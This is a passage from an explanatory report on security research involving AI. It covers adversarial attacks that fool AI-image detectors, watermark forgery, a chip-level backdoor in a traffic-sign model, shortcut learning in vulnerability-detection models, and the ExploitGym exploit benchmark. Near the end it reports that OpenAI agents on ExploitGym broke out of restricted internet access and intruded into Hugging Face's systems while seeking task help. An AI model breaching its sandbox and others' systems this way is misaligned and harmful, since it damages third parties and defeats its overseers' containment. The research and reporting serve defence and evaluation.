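| Query | Learns from the target's answers | 0.738 | 0.657 | 0.571 |

The diverse input attack reduced the average AUROC from 0.875 to about zero. Average accuracy fell to 1.1%, so almost every altered fake was classified as real and almost every altered photograph as fake.

Attacks prepared on a single substitute were much less reliable, because they transferred well mainly between similar detectors. Images prepared on DRCT-CLIP lowered UnivFD's AUROC from 0.914 to 0.180, while those prepared on DRCT-ConvB lowered it only to 0.805. An attacker who uses several substitutes does not have to guess which type of detector the target is.

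Heavy processing harmed detection even without an attack, but it affected some detectors much more than others. The average score was 0.666. UnivFD still reached 0.897, while DRCT-ConvB fell to 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

The figure of 0.282 for attack and heavy processing combined is less certain. The paper's results for each dataset don't match its summary for three of the four detectors. Averaging them gives 0.435 instead of 0.282, and 0.020 instead of zero for unprocessed images. Both versions show that the detectors collapse under attack when images aren't processed. After heavy processing, 0.435 means that the detectors were close to guessing, while 0.282 would mean that the attack still pushed them firmly towards wrong answers.

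The strongest attack, diverse input, also changed the images most. Its LPIPS distance from the original was 0.161, compared with 0.092 for the ordinary ensemble attack, so someone who had both the original and the altered image could spot the difference more easily.

### The test on HIVE

Mavali and colleagues also attacked HIVE, a commercial detector whose internals are secret. They prepared 200 images using all four academic detectors and uploaded them through HIVE's free web page, which limited how many they could test. HIVE's average AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.766, and HIVE's team confirmed the result.

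This percentage understates the damage. HIVE lost almost half of its advantage over pure guessing, which scores 0.5. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of photographs, it caught 99% of the fakes before the attack and only 30% afterwards.

On the Chameleon images, raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 increased the share of fakes that HIVE recognised from 72% to 82%, but reduced its accuracy on photographs from 82% to 69.4%. The researchers think the stronger noise itself led HIVE to classify images as artificial. The larger budget would therefore help an attacker discredit a genuine photograph, while the smaller one would work better for passing off a fake.

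### A more robust feature extractor

UnivFD is a simple classifier that works on the image features CLIP extracts. As a defence, Mavali and colleagues replaced CLIP with RobustCLIP, a version that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples so that small changes to an image hardly affect the extracted features. They only had to retrain the classifier.

They tested two versions of RobustCLIP, trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Under the diverse input attack, the 4/255 version raised UnivFD's AUROC from about zero to 0.757 according to the paper's text, or 0.722 according to its table. On unaltered images, it lowered the AUROC by 7.0 percentage points, from 0.914 to 0.844. The 2/255 version lowered it by only 3.1 points but gave less protection against the attack. A platform that rarely faces such attacks might therefore prefer the original detector.

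The test of RobustCLIP used the same attacks as the tests of the undefended detectors. It does not show what would happen if an attacker prepared images on RobustCLIP itself, whereas Dompteur was tested against an attacker who knew its filter.

### The RAID benchmark

Many developers never test their detectors against good attacks, partly because preparing them takes expertise and computing time. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) prepared such attacks and published the resulting 216,000 altered images, which anyone can run through a detector. The team came from several Italian universities and Ruhr University.

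They started with 4,800 photographs and 19,200 fakes from four generators. They made nine altered versions of each image, using three attack methods at three perturbation budgets (8/255, 16/255 and 32/255). They prepared each attack on seven detectors at once to make it more likely to work on others.

Mavali and colleagues object that RAID's changes are too visible and that its creators did not check whether the changes survive compression. Ricker and Fischer co-wrote both papers. The objection refers to the 2025 version of the RAID paper, and the revised version addresses some of it. RAID's average LPIPS distance is 0.09 at the smallest budget, below the 0.161 of Mavali's strongest attack, though the two tests used different images. It rises to 0.24 and 0.40 at the larger budgets, which Eddoubi and colleagues recommend for testing. They now say that they do not consider RAID's changes imperceptible.

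The revised paper also tests compression on images made in a similar way. At a budget of 16/255, JPEG compression hardly weakened the attack on convolutional detectors. For three detectors based on CLIP, compression reduced the relative drop in AUROC from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%, which is still serious.

Eddoubi and colleagues argue that a detector that fails on RAID's images, which were not designed to fool that particular detector, will almost certainly fail against a more determined attacker, but that passing proves little. Of their seven detectors, the one that examines small patches of an image was the most resistant to attacks prepared on the others, yet its AUROC fell to 0.00 when they attacked it directly.

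On nine detectors not used to make the images, the relative drop at 16/255 ranged from 12.6% to 81.1%. The smallest drops are hard to interpret because random noise within the same limits caused drops of up to 15.9% in the original seven detectors. In a small trial of commercial tools, Sightengine's detector recognised 66% of 50 unaltered fakes and none of the altered ones, while HIVE's rate fell from 60% to 44%.

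### Forging a watermark

A company that runs an image generator can mark its images instead of relying on a detector. With a semantic watermark, the generator starts from noise that contains a secret pattern. To check an image, the company runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern. The watermark survives compression well because the pattern affects the picture's arrangement and details instead of being added as a faint overlay.

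In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can copy a semantic watermark from a single image. For example, if Alice asks an image service for a picture of a cat, an attacker can transfer that picture's watermark to a photograph of the moon landing. The service then identifies the photograph as AI-generated and names Alice as its creator.

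The researchers, all at Ruhr University, found that an attacker can use a different, publicly available model to estimate the starting noise of a picture with a semantic watermark. The estimate is good enough for an attack even if the company keeps its own model secret, which was supposed to keep the watermark safe. The attacker can then alter an existing picture until it appears to come from that noise, or use the noise to generate a new picture. The attack worked best when the two models' autoencoders behaved similarly, which also helps explain why it transferred between separately trained models.

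The researchers altered 100 pictures for each of four target models. With Gaussian Shading, a watermark that can identify individual users, between 95% and 100% of the forgeries passed the check. With Tree-Ring, which only shows that an image came from the service, at least 84% passed on three models but 23% on FLUX.1. The altered pictures had visible distortions. Newly generated pictures have no original to compare them with, and between 88% and 100% of them passed as Gaussian Shading images after several tries per image.

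Requiring a closer match to the pattern would also reject many genuine images, because ordinary compression and noise weaken a genuine watermark about as much as forgery does.

*SemBind* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later defence from the University of Science and Technology of China, links the watermark to what the picture shows. A secret program turns the picture's content into a code, which changes part of the watermark. If an attacker moves the watermark from a picture of a cat to one of the moon landing, the code no longer fits and the check fails. The defence clearly reduced successful forgeries with four kinds of watermark. Linking more of the watermark to the content gives better protection but makes the watermark less resistant to ordinary image processing. The defence offers little protection when the forged picture shows much the same thing as the original.

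*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that an attacker without the company's model always leaves a minimum amount of distortion. If so, a better check might detect this distortion, even though the thresholds tested in Bochum could not.

### A backdoor in the chip

These attacks all alter the input, whereas a backdoor makes the model itself misbehave whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears. Defenders usually check for backdoors in the model's parameters, the numbers it has learned, or in its behaviour. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put a backdoor in the chip that runs the model, a part these checks do not cover. Two of the researchers were in Berlin, and the other three, including Paar, were at MPI-SP.

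The chip contains a small hidden circuit that does nothing at first. The attacker later loads it with a short list of replacement parameters for a particular model. While that model runs, the circuit swaps them in. The stored model never changes, so checking the file doesn't reveal anything wrong.

The researchers built this into the design of a commercial accelerator from Xilinx and targeted a model that recognises traffic signs. Replacing 30 parameters, or 0.069% of the total, was enough to make the model read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign when the trigger, which covered 6.25% of the image, was present. The circuit grew by 0.24%, and the model ran no more slowly. These figures imply that the model had about 43,000 parameters, so the result does not show how many replacements a much larger model would need.

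This attack is far harder to carry out than altering a picture. Someone has to tamper with the chip before or during manufacture, and someone has to obtain the model and get access to the finished device later, for example in a car workshop. Warnecke and colleagues consider the attack realistic for states and multinational companies.

If the designer or a supplier inserted the circuit, the researchers see only one workable defence, which is to reverse-engineer the chip and search it for functions that should not be there. This is difficult because a modern chip can contain billions of transistors. Comparing the chip with a clean one doesn't help, because no clean version exists. Formal verification, a mathematical check of the design, fails because the dishonest company would carry it out.

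## Checking whether results about AI in security hold up

A model can score well for the wrong reasons even when nobody attacks it. Researchers at MPI-SP have studied this problem in vulnerability detection, where a model predicts whether source code contains a security flaw. Most studies in this field use single functions, named blocks of code that other parts of a program can call.

### Altering code without changing its meaning

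By 2023, the best models classified functions as vulnerable or safe with up to 70% accuracy. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested whether six leading models recognised flaws or only superficial features of the code. All six were language models, though far smaller than those behind today's chatbots. The first test had four steps:

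1. Train a model on ordinary functions and measure its score on a test set.
2. Change the test functions without affecting what they do, for example by adding a comment, and measure again.
3. Make the same change to the training functions, retrain the model and measure again.
4. Make a different change to the training functions, retrain and measure again.

The researchers repeated this with 11 kinds of change. On functions from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and QEMU, altering the test functions lowered average accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, from 65.7%. Training on the same change recovered about 69% of the loss, while training on a different change increased the loss to 3.2 points. The models had learned to handle the change they were trained on but had not become better at ignoring irrelevant code.

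The average loss of 2.5 points is small, but some changes lowered accuracy much more than others. Renaming the function's parameters made little difference. Adding a call to a new function that had no effect on the result lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the model.

For a second, harder test, Risse and Böhme collected about 13,100 vulnerable functions and the repaired version of each. On these pairs, the models' average accuracy was 43.4%, and the best model reached 52.7%. A model that gives both versions the same answer gets one of them right, so it scores 50%. An average below 50% means the models got both versions wrong more often than they got both right. Training on such pairs raised the average to 59.8%.

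Some of the labels were wrong. The researchers checked 100 of the supposedly vulnerable functions by hand and found that 68 had a security flaw, 23 did not, and nine were unclear. Even a perfect detector would have scored below 100% because of these errors, but still far above 43.4%.

### Why one function is rarely enough

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, questioned the task given to models that detect vulnerabilities. They surveyed 81 papers on the subject published in leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the model had to decide whether a function was vulnerable from that function alone.

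**Example: a division that may or may not crash**

This function divides some data into equal parts and returns the size of each part:

```c
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    return input_size / num_splits;
}
```

With 12 items and 3 parts, it returns 4. With 0 parts, the program crashes, because a computer cannot divide a whole number by zero. One program might call the function like this:

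```c
if (num_splits > 0)
    size = slice_size(input_size, num_splits);
```

Here the function is safe, because the caller never passes a zero. Another program might take the number straight from a file:

```c
num_splits = read_number(file);
size = slice_size(input_size, num_splits);
```

Now an attacker can crash the program by sending a file that contains a zero. The function is the same in both programs, so nobody can tell from the function alone whether it is vulnerable. (This is a simplified version of a real flaw in TensorFlow Lite, which runs machine-learning models on phones.)

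To find out how common such cases are, two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labeled "vulnerable", 100 from each of three popular datasets. Only 151 contained the flaw in question. The datasets label every function that a security patch changed as vulnerable, although a patch often also changes functions without the flaw, for example to pass along an extra value.

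All 151 flaws depended on something outside the function, most often another function or the values the caller passed in. The researchers also took 90 functions labeled "secure" and tried to invent a program in which each would be vulnerable, succeeding for 82.

They then trained a simple classifier that received only the number of times each word appeared in a function, not the word order. The table compares it with the best published models. The F1 score combines the share of flagged functions that are labelled "vulnerable" with the share of functions labelled "vulnerable" that the model flags. A perfect model scores 1.0.

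| Dataset | Truly vulnerable, out of 100 with that label | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 39 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 47 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DiverseVul | 65 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

BigVul gives the strongest evidence that a model can score well without understanding code. Only 4.5% of its functions are labeled vulnerable, so a score of 0.86 is far above what guessing would achieve. Devign is less informative because almost half of its functions are labeled vulnerable. A program that flagged every function would score about 0.65, which is higher than the word counts scored and nearly as high as the best model. Word counts did badly on DiverseVul, so that dataset may contain fewer shortcuts.

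The study shows only that the published models could have used these shortcuts, not that they did, and it covers mainly C code. A single function can still contain useful clues. For example, one that divides by an unchecked number is more suspicious than one that checks the number first. A model could use such clues to decide which functions a person should look at, even if it cannot determine whether they are vulnerable.

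A later study from BIFOLD, an AI institute in Berlin, supports the suspicion about shortcuts. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) found that a classifier using only simple measurements of code did as well as leading language models at finding vulnerabilities. When the researchers edited the code to change a measurement, the language models' predictions tended to shift with it.

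Risse and colleagues suggest several better tasks. A model could receive the whole program, or decline to answer when it lacks information. The most demanding task is to produce an input that triggers the flaw, which anyone can check by running the program on that input.

### Nine pitfalls in research on language models

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) extended the criticism from vulnerability detection to security research with large language models in general. Six of the 15 researchers were at CISPA, two at MPI-SP and one at Ruhr University. The team reviewed 72 papers published at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, looking for nine pitfalls that can make results misleading or impossible to repeat.

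The first column of numbers in the table shows how many papers clearly had a pitfall. The second also includes papers where the pitfall affected only part of the work or was probably present.

| Stage | Pitfall | What goes wrong | Clearly present | With partial and likely cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data poisoning | Nobody checks training data from the internet for planted content | 3 | 20 |
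| Data collection | Inaccurate labels | A language model labels the data and nobody checks the labels | 8 | 15 |
| Pre-training | Data leakage | The training data includes test data, or other data unavailable in practice | 15 | 47 |
| Fine-tuning | Model collapse | The model learns from other models' output and may get worse | 10 | at least 10 |
| Fine-tuning | Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 4 | 22 |
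| Prompting | Context truncation | The input is too long, so the model receives only part of it | 14 | 24 |
| Prompting | Prompt sensitivity | The result depends on one fixed or vague instruction | 13 | 23 |
| Evaluation | Surrogate fallacy | The paper draws conclusions about models it did not test | 14 | 34 |
| Evaluation | Model ambiguity | The paper does not identify the exact model | 53 | 62 |

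Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases. The first figure is less serious than it sounds, because leaving out a model's exact version counted as a pitfall, and 62 papers did this at least in part. The cases marked as likely are also unconfirmed. For example, the reviewers marked leakage as likely if the test data had been online before the model's training ended.

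Two reviewers judged each paper separately and then discussed their differences. Before the discussion, their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Evertz and colleagues chose not to publish which paper had which pitfall, to avoid harming reputations, so outsiders cannot check individual judgments.

### What the pitfalls do to results

The missing version numbers can matter a great deal. Evertz and colleagues repeated an experiment on detecting hate speech with different versions of GPT-4. One version found 82% of the hateful posts and another only 41%, so readers of a paper that just names "GPT-4" can't predict what results they would get. Attempts to extract a secret from GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 4.6% of the time with one version and 16.1% with another.

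To measure the effect of data leakage, the researchers added some of the test data to the training data of a small model that detects vulnerabilities. Adding 20% of the test data raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the score then rose almost linearly as they added more.

The researchers also looked for leakage in seven existing models, four commercial and three open. They gave each model the first half of 100 functions from a public collection of vulnerable code and asked for the rest, then did the same with 100 descriptions of code changes. No model completed any of them even approximately correctly. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the collection, although a model might still benefit from training data it cannot reproduce.

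Context truncation, in which input beyond a model's length limit is cut off, affected many of the papers on vulnerability detection. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and eight of the 15 papers used at least one model that accepted no more than 512 tokens. About half of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets are longer than that (the text of *Chasing Shadows* gives 49.3%, while its table gives an average of 52.8%), so the model may never receive the line that contains the flaw. Current models accept much longer inputs, so this mainly affects older results. But if researchers still supply only one function, a model with a longer limit still doesn't receive the surrounding code.

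In the last experiment, a small model learned from 50,000 samples of Python code and then generated new samples to train the next model. Over ten rounds, the generated code drifted further from what the first model had learned, and its quality became more variable.

### A checklist for readers

Readers can turn most of the guidelines by Evertz and colleagues into questions to ask about a paper, although the guidelines are not meant as a fixed checklist. The first question below comes from Risse and colleagues instead.

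1. Could an expert answer the question from the same information that the model received?
2. Does the paper give the exact version of the model, the date of access and the settings? For an open model, does it also say how far the model's numbers were rounded to save memory ("quantisation")?
3. Was the test data online before the model's training ended? If so, did the researchers compare results on older and newer data, or check for memorisation?
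4. If a language model produced the labels, did people check enough of them?
5. How many inputs exceeded the model's limit?
6. Do the results hold when the researchers change irrelevant details of the input or reword the instructions?
7. How much of the training data came from the internet or from other models, and how did the researchers check it?
8. Do the conclusions apply only to the models tested?

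A paper can fail on one of these points and still be useful. For example, researchers often cannot find out what data a commercial model was trained on, but they can disclose that limitation.

### How far the criticism reaches

The papers covered in *Chasing Shadows* are from 2023 and 2024, and the models that Risse and Böhme tested are older. A flawed benchmark also can't show that AI is unable to find software vulnerabilities. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical vulnerabilities, as Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell*. According to OpenAI, AI had found them before attackers did.

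According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, researchers working with an OpenAI model took two weeks to turn a two-year-old bug into working exploits, which are attacks that use a flaw. The bug had stumped human developers. A working exploit is strong evidence because it does not depend on anyone's labels.

However, a success like this does not show how many false alarms the same models raise or how many flaws they miss. A company deciding whether to rely on AI audits needs both numbers, and only systematic tests can provide them. The repaired functions that Risse and Böhme collected would still be useful for such tests if the model also received the surrounding code.

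### ExploitGym: measuring working attacks

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that requires working exploits. Three of the 16 researchers, including Holz, were at MPI-SP. Others were at American universities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies helped run some of the experiments, which included their own models, but the academic researchers designed the test.

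ExploitGym contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The test covers AI agents, which are models that can run programs and act on the results. It works as follows:

1. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it.
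2. It has two hours to turn the flaw into an attack that runs code without permission.
3. To prove success, it has to retrieve a secret value that it could not otherwise reach.
4. A second AI agent checks that the attack used the intended flaw, rather than an easier one or a published exploit.

The table shows how many attacks succeeded when the programs' standard defences were switched off. The companies had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop their models from helping with attacks.

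| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The best model succeeded in 17.5% of cases. Switching on the standard defences substantially reduced the success rate, but not to zero. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempt, or roughly $260 per working exploit including failed attempts.

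These results date from May 2026, and newer models would probably do better. A low score also doesn't always mean a lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor, but it spent an average of only 14 minutes on each task, while Opus 4.6 spent 67.

ExploitGym avoids the main weakness of the older tests because an agent cannot retrieve the secret value by counting words. But it starts from a known flaw, so it does not measure how well a model finds new ones. The final check also relies on an AI agent's judgment, which Evertz and colleagues say people should verify.

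Leakage also remains a problem, and it can now happen during the test itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol were working on ExploitGym in an environment with very restricted internet access. They gained unrestricted access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity*, they were apparently searching for information that would help solve the tasks, but Hugging Face did not have it.

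Using only test data from after a model's training ended, as Evertz and colleagues recommend, would not prevent this. Testers also have to seal the environment properly and check what the agent did, because a correct answer alone does not show how the agent got it.
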